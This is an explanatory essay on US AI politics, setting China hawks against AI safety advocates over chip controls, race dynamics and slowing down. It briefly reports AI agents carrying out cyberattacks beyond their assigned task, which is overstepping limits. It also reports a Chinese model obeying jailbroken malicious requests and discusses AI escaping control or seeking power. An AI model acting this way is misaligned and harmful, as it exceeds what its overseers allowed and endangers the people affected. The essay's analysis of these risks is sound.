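# Where China Hawks and AI Safety Advocates Disagree

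## The two camps and what they have agreed on

China hawks and AI safety advocates are two loose camps in American politics. China hawks treat rivalry with the Chinese state as the main problem of US policy and favour hard measures against China. AI safety advocates worry chiefly about catastrophe from advanced AI, either because someone misuses it (to build a biological weapon, say) or because people lose control of it. Both camps have wanted the United States to keep its most advanced AI chips out of China, though for different reasons. They disagree about much else, and there are disagreements within each camp too.

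### Terms

"Compute" means the chips and data centres that train and run AI models, and the amount of calculation they perform. A frontier developer, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is a company that trains the most capable models. These companies mostly sell access to their best models without releasing the parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so its maker cannot recall it.

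Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In AI politics, the word usually refers to proposals to stop states from passing their own AI rules.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that on 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" where they had written "AI". The order was a change of wording, not evidence that any system had overtaken people. Safety advocates who want to prohibit superintelligence use the word in its older, narrower sense.

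### Three groups that invoke China

Security hawks put denying China technology above American sales and trade deals. John Moolenaar, a Michigan Republican who chairs the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, is probably the clearest example. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, in November 2026, though the board reinstated him eleven days later. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar Statement on Jensen Huang's Resignation from NVIDIA* (2026), Moolenaar wished the company success but said that no American firm should give Chinese companies its most advanced chips.

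That falls short of a full embargo. When Margaret Brennan pressed him three days later, in an interview published in CBS News' *Transcript* (2026), Moolenaar separated the "crown jewels", Nvidia's Blackwell and Rubin chips, from older or weaker chips, which he thinks companies may keep selling because they do not threaten national security. He credited the Trump administration with prohibiting Blackwell and Rubin sales. He still wants Congress to write the controls into law, because a statute outlasts an administration and lets companies plan. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that week that the administration already had the authority it needed.

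Security hawks sit in both parties. According to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026), Republican Senator Jim Banks and Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren championed one of the chip bills before Congress in November 2026. Republican Senator Pete Ricketts sponsored another, and Democrat Bill Foster and Republican Bill Huizenga sponsored a third in the House.

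Accelerationists also talk constantly about China, but draw nearly the opposite lesson. They want companies to develop and sell AI as fast as possible under few rules. The American Conservative's *How AI Is Splitting the Right* explains their reasoning. They believe the United States is racing China for the most advanced AI and could lose if it accepts any constraint or hesitates. They therefore want Washington to preempt state laws, regulate lightly and commit the whole country to building AI infrastructure. The article's examples are the venture capitalists David Sacks and Marc Andreessen. Sacks was Trump's AI and crypto adviser until March 2026, when he moved to co-chair the president's technology advisory council.

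President Trump belongs with the accelerationists. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) described him as "all gas, no brakes" on AI. *Maga base exasperated as Trump embraces AI* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he called fears about AI safety a "hoax" and accused people who want a slowdown of a "sick conspiracy" to help China. His administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 promoted faster permits for data centres, fewer regulatory obstacles and exports of American AI technology. Accelerationists and security hawks disagree most directly over exports. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Huang, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell one of its stronger chips, the H200, to approved Chinese customers.

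The White House is not uniformly accelerationist, though. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Bessent spent months in near-daily meetings with officials who worry about the lack of safeguards, according to The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which relays Wall Street Journal reporting. In May 2026, Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute phone call to drop an executive order that would have tightened oversight of new models. Wiles and Bessent later got Trump to sign a weaker version. Trump then rejected a plan for an industry-funded regulator on the advice of Huang, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk. These accounts of private conversations are second-hand, but they are consistent with what Trump has said in public.

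The populist right is hostile to both Beijing and large technology companies. Its best-known voices on AI are Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist. Hawley introduced a bill in January 2025 to forbid trade and joint research in AI with China, and has since made opposing AI at home a growing part of his political identity. The American Conservative places him among the right's "Skeptics", who worry about workers, children, local communities and the power of a small elite. Many Skeptics remember what globalisation did to American manufacturing and expect AI to do something similar but faster, a result Bannon calls "technofeudalism".

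Accelerationists see beating China as a reason to leave the technology companies alone. Populists disagree, and even someone deeply hostile to Beijing can want American companies to stop. Bannon has joined Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, in demanding a pause in AI development, and Amy Kremer, who founded Women for Trump, has been rallying conservatives against data centres in West Virginia.

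These groups are loosely defined, and people move between them. The American Conservative thinks the vast majority of elected Republicans belong to none of the committed factions. It describes them as pro-business politicians who know little about AI policy and usually side with the techno-optimists. It also notes that the right splits differently over selling advanced chips to China than over other AI issues.

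### Regulation or a halt

Safety advocates agree that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe and disagree about whether anyone should be building it at all.

The larger and richer wing wants to let frontier developers continue under binding rules, which might cover safety testing, incident reporting and outside audits. In *The AI Factions*, a guide to the groups that shape AI politics, Gage (2026) identifies this wing's electoral arm as the Public First network, which supports candidates of both parties. Anthropic gave $40 million to the network's nonprofit, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave to its political action committees, which spend money on campaigns. Anthropic builds the technology whose dangers it warns about, arguing that if somebody is going to be at the frontier anyway, safety-minded companies should be there.

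People and companies can support some AI regulation without being safety advocates. In May 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed an Illinois bill that would require safety reports from AI developers, as Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* noted. The bill appealed to OpenAI partly because similar laws in several big states would amount to a national standard, which companies can accept.

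The other wing wants a halt. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, argues that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence and that an international agreement should stop anyone from building one. On this view a reporting rule would not solve the problem, because a developer could comply fully and still build a system that escapes control. Others want something narrower, such as a temporary pause or a ban that applies to superintelligence but not to ordinary AI products.

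Safety advocates also have allies who do not share their main concern. Gage distinguishes them from a faction she calls AI Populists, who draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors and worry more about who controls AI than about the technology itself. AI-focused committees spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections, including $44.4 million from groups that a widely used tracker labels "pro-safety". The $44.4 million combines both factions' spending, so it overstates how much people worried about catastrophe spent.

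### Chips and theft

In October 2022 the Commerce Department, under President Biden, began requiring licences to sell China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. These rules are export controls, which ban the sale of certain goods or services abroad or require a licence for it. The department tightened them in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 it announced a wider framework of limits on chip sales to dozens of other countries, largely to keep chips from reaching China or Russia through them. The controls affect AI because training a frontier model takes very large numbers of advanced chips, which few companies can make.

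Hawks support the controls because they believe American chips in Chinese data centres would strengthen China's army and police. Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on Moolenaar's committee, said in Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) that the Chinese Communist Party wants the best chips to modernise its military and run its surveillance state, including the persecution of the Uyghurs.

Safety advocates can support the same policy without any premise about China's government. The Substack essay *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that the risk to human survival grows as more actors acquire powerful AI, and that export controls reduce this risk by limiting the number of such actors. But the essay warns against assuming, as American researchers often do, that everyone, including Chinese colleagues, ought to support the controls. People may agree that few actors should have powerful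 AI and still disagree about which ones. Controls create winners and losers, and the Americans who design them tend to picture themselves among the winners.

The essay replies to Zilan Qian, who had argued that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of safety in China and elsewhere. If the United States withholds chips in the name of safety, Chinese researchers and officials have reason to hear any later talk of safety as a cover for rivalry. The essay concedes that blocking Chinese frontier models hampers engagement, and it says that models of the time seemed well below a dangerous level, which weakens the case for stopping China from having them. It suggests refusing to sell the chips but letting Chinese companies rent computing power that American providers could monitor. A security hawk would find that hard to accept. Moolenaar lists remote access among the gaps he wants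 closed, so even where the two camps agree, their reasons can lead to different rules.

The camps have also agreed on protecting AI laboratories from theft. A trained model is a set of files, and anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. Hawks worry about losing a national advantage. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, told Semafor in January 2025 that the United States could not let the Chinese Communist Party "smuggle or steal this critical technology". Safety advocates worry that a thief can strip out a model's safeguards, whichever government employs him. In May 2026, Anthropic called for both stricter export controls and stronger defences against Chinese theft of intellectual property.

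The two camps cooperated openly in January 2025. Amodei and Matt Pottinger, a hawk who had been deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, urged the incoming administration in a joint Wall Street Journal article to keep and strengthen the chip controls. Around the same time, Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi wrote a joint letter to the Commerce Department supporting the wider framework. Opposition to the framework was also bipartisan. Republican Senator Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Maria Cantwell, the leaders of the Senate Commerce Committee, warned against "draconian restrictions" that would cede ground to China, and Nvidia said the rules would weaken American competitiveness. The Trump administration abandoned the framework that May.

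The Amodei article proves less about safety advocates in general than it might seem to. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains commercially when they lack chips, so its support does not establish what people without that interest think. The 2026 elections provide some later evidence of overlap. The Public First network backed Ricketts, who sponsored one of the chip bills, and he won while most of the other Republicans it backed lost. Gage does not say whether the network backed him because of chips.

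### Who holds power

Trump controls the executive branch until January 2029, including the Commerce Department, which issues or refuses the export licences. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 and will take control when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is in line to become Speaker of the House.

Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and Republicans at least 173, with three races still open, according to the Associated Press count of 24 November in ABC News' *Democrats clinch a historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44. Mary Peltola's win in Alaska was the Democrats' ninth Senate flip, the most in a midterm since 1958, according to KSL's *Democrats flipped 9 US Senate seats*.

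Even with these large majorities, Democrats cannot make law alone, because Trump has promised to use his veto. "I'll become Mr. Veto," he said before the vote, adding that the two sides would probably make deals at some point, as quoted in NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate, which leaves Democrats 31 and 11 short on these figures. The majorities do give them the power to investigate, to block nominees and to bargain over bills that must pass.

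Voters gave Democrats some reason to act on AI. In an NBC exit poll, 56 per cent said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. It is unclear what Democrats will do. Jeffries declined in October to rule out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). About two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which aims to curb AI's dangers without giving up American leadership, and many of them will have to decide what to do when those aims conflict.

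Jeffries and the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, both support adding chip restrictions, the one policy that hawks and safety advocates share, to the annual defence bill. The outgoing Congress may therefore advance the restrictions before the new majorities take office.

Beyond chips and theft, the camps argue over whether staying ahead of China and avoiding catastrophe are one goal or two, and whether the United States can risk slowing down. They also disagree about government oversight of compute at home, chip sales to the Gulf states, preemption of state safety laws, and promoting American open-weight models. The remaining disputes are about whether the government should build AGI itself, whether anyone should be allowed to build superintelligence, and whether Washington could trust an agreement with Beijing.

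## Staying ahead of China and avoiding catastrophe as separate goals

China hawks want the best American AI to stay ahead of the best Chinese AI, and they judge a policy by its effect on that lead. AI safety advocates want a low chance of catastrophe, and which country is ahead matters to them only indirectly. The United States could have a twelve-month lead with a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe or with a 30 per cent chance. The two camps can therefore agree on a policy that serves both goals and disagree on one that serves one goal but sets back the other.

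A hawk may answer that losing to China would itself be the catastrophe. Vice President JD Vance has warned that a pause to work on safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. But losing control of AI is a separate danger, and racing harder may increase it while making Chinese domination less likely, so somebody still has to weigh one risk against the other.

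Few people care about only one of these goals. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, argues for both, partly on the ground that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. It cites a test by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, in which a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests that used a common trick for evading safeguards, compared with 8 per cent for American models. If the leader is also the more careful developer, who leads affects the chance of catastrophe. But the test measured compliance with malicious requests, which is little evidence of which country could keep control of a superintelligence.

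Some safety advocates doubt that a superintelligence built in a liberal democracy would be good for humanity. The forum writer alesziegler, in *alesziegler's quick takes*, prefers the American political system to the Chinese one but finds confidence that it would be good "wholly unfounded". He concludes that chip controls make sense only for people who have that confidence. That seems too strong, since controls might also help by reducing the number of countries able to build dangerous AI, as *Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues.

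### Slowing China, speeding up America, slowing both

Suppose the United States is four years from building AI that could cause a catastrophe, and China is five years away. These figures are invented, but they help sort the policies.

| Policy | US arrives | China arrives | American lead | Time before the first arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Year 4 | Year 5 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Slow China by a year | Year 4 | Year 6 | 2 years | 4 years |
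| Speed up the US by a year | Year 3 | Year 5 | 2 years | 3 years |
| Slow both by a year | Year 5 | Year 6 | 1 year | 5 years |

Chip controls and protection against theft slow China, while faster permits for data centres and lighter regulation speed up the United States. Either approach doubles the lead, so someone who cared only about the lead would have no reason to prefer one. A safety advocate would prefer slowing China, because speeding up the United States gives the people trying to make AI safe a year less to do it.

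Dario Amodei of Anthropic made the same distinction in a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. He said a country can stay ahead by accelerating or by holding back its adversary, and that the more it accelerates, "the less time you have to be careful". He expected some acceleration to be necessary anyway. He liked export controls because they widen the gap without reducing that time.

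Slowing both countries leaves the lead unchanged, so a hawk could in principle accept it. Hawks mostly object because they doubt that China would slow down. If the United States slowed down alone, both countries would arrive in year five and the lead would be gone.

In the table, slowing China does not delay the first dangerous AI, which still arrives after four years. This is awkward for safety advocates who support chip controls, because the controls give safety researchers more time only if the United States uses some of its longer lead to slow down. The extra lead may also be temporary. In AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First*, Miles Brundage and Grace Werner argue that controls have slowed China but only postpone its catching up, and that Chinese researchers have responded to scarcity by using their chips more efficiently.

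Some safety measures hardly affect the dates. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* guesses that a developer might spend $25 million testing a model that costs $25 billion or more to train, at most a thousandth as much. A hawk has little reason to oppose a rule that cheap unless he expects it to become more demanding.

### The race model

In the table, each country's speed changes only when a policy changes it, but in a race each side also reacts to the other. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

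Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. Only that team's s affects the outcome. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and the other team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity is also the highest chance of disaster a team would accept to win the race itself if the alternative were certain success for its rival, so a team with enmity of 0.6 would accept up to a 60 per cent chance.

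Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let d be the leader's advantage. The leader would like to be as safe as it can without giving its rival a reason to overtake. The rival reasons as follows:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below s − d, because it has to make up the gap d.
2. If it does that, its AI works with probability just under s − d, so overtaking is worth just under s − d.
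3. If it holds back, the leader wins and succeeds with probability s, and the rival gets 1 − e when that happens. Holding back is therefore worth s(1 − e).
4. The rival gains by overtaking if s − d is greater than s(1 − e). That simplifies to se > d, or s > d/e.

So the leader can choose a safety level of at most d/e, or complete safety if d is at least as large as e. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, s = d/e capped at 1, and explain that beyond this point the rival would not gain enough from winning to justify the extra risk.

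Suppose d = 0.3 and e = 0.6. Then s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 0.5. Holding back is worth 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 to the rival. Overtaking is worth no more, because the rival would have to cut safety to 0.2. If the leader chose safety of 0.6, holding back would be worth 0.24 and overtaking nearly 0.3, so the rival would overtake.

If a policy widens the lead to 0.4 and enmity stays at 0.6, safety rises to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67, and the chance of disaster falls to about 0.33. If the policy also raises enmity to 1, safety falls to 0.4 and the chance of disaster rises to 0.6. If enmity rises to 0.8, the chance of disaster stays the same as before the policy. Until the leader reaches complete safety, widening the lead makes the race safer only if the lead grows by a larger percentage than enmity.

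A hawk who cares only about the lead would call this policy a success in either case, since the lead grew by a third. A safety advocate would want to know what happened to enmity, and many hawks should too. The leader wins the race in every version of the example, but when enmity rises to 1, the chance that the winner's AI works drops from 0.5 to 0.4.

In this derivation, only the rival's enmity counts. If the United States is ahead of China, the formula depends on how much Beijing minds losing, and American hostility matters only if it changes that. Armstrong and colleagues suggest lowering enmity by building trust, sharing technologies or merging projects. Most security hawks would reject at least the last two.

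Knowing more can also make the race more dangerous, because a team that can see a rival close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. For two teams with enmity of 0.6 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 0.6, the paper's formulas give a one-half chance of disaster if neither team knows its own or its rival's capability, and a two-thirds chance if both teams know both.

### Do chip controls raise enmity?

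Beijing has reacted badly to at least one plan to preserve the American lead. In September 2026 Amodei proposed slowing AI development while tightening chip controls on China, and Beijing called the plan a Cold War script (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused him of trying to preserve American hegemony and shut China out of governing AI (Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*). Such public anger is weak evidence about e, which depends on how much danger China would accept to avoid losing, because Beijing might have said the same things without becoming any more reckless.

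*Export Controls Are AI Safety* argues that export controls do limited damage to cooperation with China on AI safety. The US government restricts chips, while the people talking to Chinese researchers usually work for independent organisations, and some work on shared safety frameworks has succeeded with the controls in force. The essay also argues that it is condescending to assume China would take no precautions without Western help.

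Anthropic says that talks with China on safety go best when the United States has a large advantage. If so, a wider lead might not increase hostility. But Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and might start if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. In their view, American policy meant to beat China could make it a more determined rival.

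Nobody has measured e, so the model cannot show whether chip controls help. But it implies that anyone who defends them on safety grounds needs a view on China's reaction as well as on the size of the lead.

### What the model leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues measure the lead in the formula, d, on the same scale as safety, where 1 is all the speed a team could gain by abandoning its precautions. Estimates of the lead are usually in months, such as the "several months or more" in Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, so using them in the formula requires an assumption about how much time a developer saves by skipping precautions.

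The gap that matters most in the model is between the top two teams, and both may be American. Alberto thinks OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier. If he is right, slowing China with chip controls does not change that gap. However, two American companies presumably mind losing to each other less than the US government minds losing to China, and Congress can bind both companies with one law.

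The model assumes that all teams have the same enmity and that it never exceeds 1. Armstrong and colleagues mention but set aside teams that hate each other so much that they would prefer disaster to a rival's victory. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Accepting such a risk would not by itself put enmity above 1. In the model, someone who would accept a 10 per cent risk to stop a safe Chinese victory has enmity of about 0.1, and a lead of 0.1 over such a rival would be enough for complete safety, whereas the worked example uses a much higher level of enmity.

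Precautions in the model make the winner's AI more likely to work, but they always slow a team down, and the model has no government to require them. In *AI arms race*, a discussion of the paper on the forum LessWrong, one reader replied that developers may need some safety just to make AI work in the real world, and someone suggested adding a regulator. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes another race model, by Stafford and colleagues, in which spending on safety can raise the risk because it encourages teams to deploy less mature systems sooner. In both models, closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

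Perhaps the most important omission is time. The teams choose their precautions once, and nobody learns how to make AI safer while waiting. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) includes time. Two firms choose at every moment how fast to develop, from a complete pause to full speed, while knowledge of how to make AI safe advances at its own steady rate. When the hazard is low, the firms race, and two firms that are level never slow down together permanently. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also lets safety improve with time, but it acknowledges two limitations. Its two identical players are a simplification, and it takes the rate of learning as given, although players could in fact spend more on safety research.

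*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026) models a race in which the frontrunner and the laggard can each choose to stop. A player that accepts a moratorium is certain to avoid catastrophe if it wins. A player that races avoids catastrophe with probability 0.85 if it wins, but gains speed over a rival that has stopped. Luck also affects who wins, so the stronger player sometimes loses. The loser of a safe race gets 1 − W, where W is the size of the winner's advantage, so W plays roughly the same role as enmity in the older model.

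### Spending the lead

In the race model, the leader voluntarily uses its whole lead to improve safety, because it gains nothing from finishing early and knows exactly how much danger its choices create. The safety case for widening the American lead depends on the United States behaving at least a little like this leader.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in June 2024, in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, that a healthy lead over China would let the United States "cash in" part of it to get safety right. For example, it could put extra work into alignment (making AI pursue the goals people intend) when AI begins to improve itself rapidly. Washington could then use its strong position to set up an international safety regime.

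In the ChinaTalk interview, Amodei argued that if the United States and China are level, both have good reason to keep pushing AI forward, and any American law that slows developers lets China jump ahead. But if the United States had a two-year lead, he said, "maybe we can spend six months" of it on safety, which would leave the country eighteen months ahead. He added that the plan might prove futile.

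In an essay two months later, Amodei wrote that he hoped to use the time to develop interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, into something like a brain scan that could detect a model's tendency to lie or seek power. A lead of one or two years might determine whether that scan worked before the most powerful systems arrived. By May 2026 Anthropic was calling for a lead of 12 to 24 months. It warned that in a close race, companies would feel pressure to release models without prudent testing and governments would hesitate to regulate them.

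This seems right but incomplete. A six-month delay is easier for a country with a two-year lead than for one with a two-month lead. But the leading country doesn't have to delay. It could use its lead to earn more money, build better weapons or get further ahead.

Rendall and colleagues raise this objection to Aschenbrenner's argument. They write that he assumed Washington would treat a safety regime as an important goal, but that the Trump administration has announced that it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would be aligned. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has come close to ruling out trading speed for safety in the armed forces. Lawfare quotes him as saying that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". A later president might think differently, but Amodei expected the critical period to fall between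 2026 and 2030, and Trump holds office for much of it.

Amodei is one of the best-known advocates of building up a lead and then using it to slow down and address risk. But in a footnote to the 2025 essay, he was "quite skeptical" that even companies within democracies would slow down, given how much money AI could make. He compared the attempt to stopping a freight train with a toe, though he thought that truly compelling evidence of danger might just make it possible.

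The plan also works only if China tolerates falling behind. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed the United States could reach superintelligence without a Chinese attack, and China might also threaten sabotage to deter the attempt. In *The Race to What*, Bauschard (2026) asks how Beijing would respond to an overwhelming American advantage, and why we should assume that the United States would still control AI that powerful.

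By September 2026, Amodei had decided that developers must now improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task. He thought an extra year or two, if developers used it well, could greatly reduce the danger.

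The plan tries to create the missing obligation. Outside evaluators would work inside each company and check whether it keeps its safety commitments, and companies in democracies would agree on common standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei acknowledged that some of this coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. He also insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, so the plan includes chip controls to protect the American lead while companies used part of it to slow down.

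Many hawks do not want to give up any of the US lead for safety. Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), and Leavy (2026) sided with him in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei and his hawkish critics agree that the United States should be ahead and that China should not get the best chips. But if the lead reached two years, Amodei would give up some of it for safety, which his critics would see as giving it to China.

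## The argument that the United States must not slow down

The case for refusing to slow down, which accelerationists make and many hawks accept, has four premises:

1. China is racing the United States for the same prize.
2. The first country to reach the prize gains a lasting advantage.
3. Safety rules cost American developers a meaningful amount of speed.
4. A Chinese victory would be worse than the extra risk of an accident that comes from going faster.

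If all four are true, a safety rule that protects Americans from one danger exposes them to a greater one. Someone who expects a serious chance of catastrophe from AI can still accept this argument if they think losing to China would be worse.

Politicians rarely state all four premises together. In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), Vance told other governments that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He thought building power plants and chip factories would win it, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. Senator Ted Cruz stated the premise about values most plainly. At a September 2025 event covered in Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers*, he said that whichever nation wins the race, "the values of that nation will dominate AI". Cruz wanted to put beating China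 ahead of regulating AI for safety, and a week earlier he had introduced a bill to let AI companies apply for temporarily looser rules.

The argument had become federal policy by then. In a foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump described "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative. In the introduction, his advisers called the plan "our roadmap to victory". Its three parts cover faster innovation, more infrastructure, and diplomacy and security abroad. The recommendations include cutting regulation, discouraging state AI laws, buying more AI for the government (especially the military) and encouraging open-weight models. Some would please safety advocates, such as research into how AI models work and government testing of frontier models for national security risks.

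Rubin, Damle and colleagues (2025) point out in *President Trump's AI Action Plan* that the administration's 28-page plan is not formally binding. But Trump signed three executive orders along with it. According to TIME, the orders sped up permits for large AI infrastructure projects, promoted exports of American AI and stopped the government from buying AI with a partisan bias.

### What China is racing for

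People who make the race argument disagree about what winning means. For Aschenbrenner, it means reaching AGI first, and he thinks the survival of the free world depends on who does. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He told Axios that he measures American success by market share. David Sacks likewise defines winning as a world that runs on American chips, models and software.

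If the competition is for market share, China is certainly taking part. In 2017 its State Council set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, and the government's AI+ Initiative promotes AI use across Chinese industry.

The evidence that Beijing is racing to AGI is much weaker. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 commits China only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, technologies that benefit a country through widespread use. The government has also made no concerted move to centralise the country's computing power, which a serious state effort to build AGI would probably require.

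Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at Cambridge, and the independent researcher Kristy Loke reached a similar conclusion in The Wire China. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent or that current methods would be enough to reach it. In their view, the race to AGI is between American companies.

In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues, like Rendall and colleagues, that the story of a US–China race to a decisive advantage is dangerous partly because it could be self-fulfilling. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, saw a small example of this at a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just as the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made life very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

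Some evidence supports the hawks too. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones, but that may reflect a lack of chips and money more than a lack of ambition. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on computing power would not make sense for companies with so little of it. If so, Chinese companies could stop holding back once the shortage ends. Money is already easier to raise. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, was worth $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and about $65 billion by mid-July.

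The claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI currently has little support, although outsiders could easily miss a change of plan. But Americans deciding whether to slow down also need to know how close Chinese companies are, whatever Beijing intends.

### How far behind China is

The most widely quoted estimate comes from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model, in April 2026 and found its capabilities about eight months behind the frontier. The evaluation used nine benchmarks in five areas, according to Digital Today (2026), and put the model roughly level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025.

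The eight months is therefore the time between an American release and a Chinese release of about the same quality. It does not measure how long China will need to match today's American models, which could take longer if it cannot get the chips. CAISI also compared only publicly released models. If American companies hold back their best models for longer than Chinese companies do, the real gap is wider.

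In July 2026 CAISI judged that GLM-5.2, a newer model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had probably been the most capable open-weight model in the world at its release but was still behind the American frontier. Another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, then released Kimi K3. CAISI tested it on ExploitBench, which measures how many of the steps towards a working cyberattack a model can complete. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and beat GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model for cyberattacks in June.

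On broader tests, Kimi K3 came close to the American models of the day. In the results Moonshot published, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to a count by the blogger scaling01 in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Kimi K3 came third, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis. This ranking is better evidence because Moonshot chose which benchmark results to publish. The German broadcaster DW (2026) described China that summer as lagging by "just a few months". Companies in both countries have released newer models since.

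These estimates measure different things, and none measures distance from AGI. Still, none suggests a US lead close to the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic wants, so accelerationists can fairly say that the United States has little lead to spare.

### Whether being first would last

In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead, in technology and other areas, that is large enough to achieve "complete world domination". *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, notes that advocates of racing usually avoid the term. Amodei, for example, has written of "robust military superiority", which is a weaker claim.

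The best reason to expect a lasting advantage is that AI may speed up the development of AI. Rendall and colleagues quote two researchers, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling up AI without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, an eight-month lead would equal nearly seven years of progress at today's rate. A country that far ahead might be able to find its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build a missile defence that nothing could get through. Its rival's nuclear weapons would then no longer deter it. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* goes further and treats the winner's monopoly as practically endless.

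There are several reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countries could protect their nuclear forces with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Spies might steal the winning model. New weapons would still have to be procured and produced, and AI may speed up those stages much less than it speeds up research. The United States could not keep its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and another article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, predicts that Chinese developers would follow closely behind any American superintelligence.

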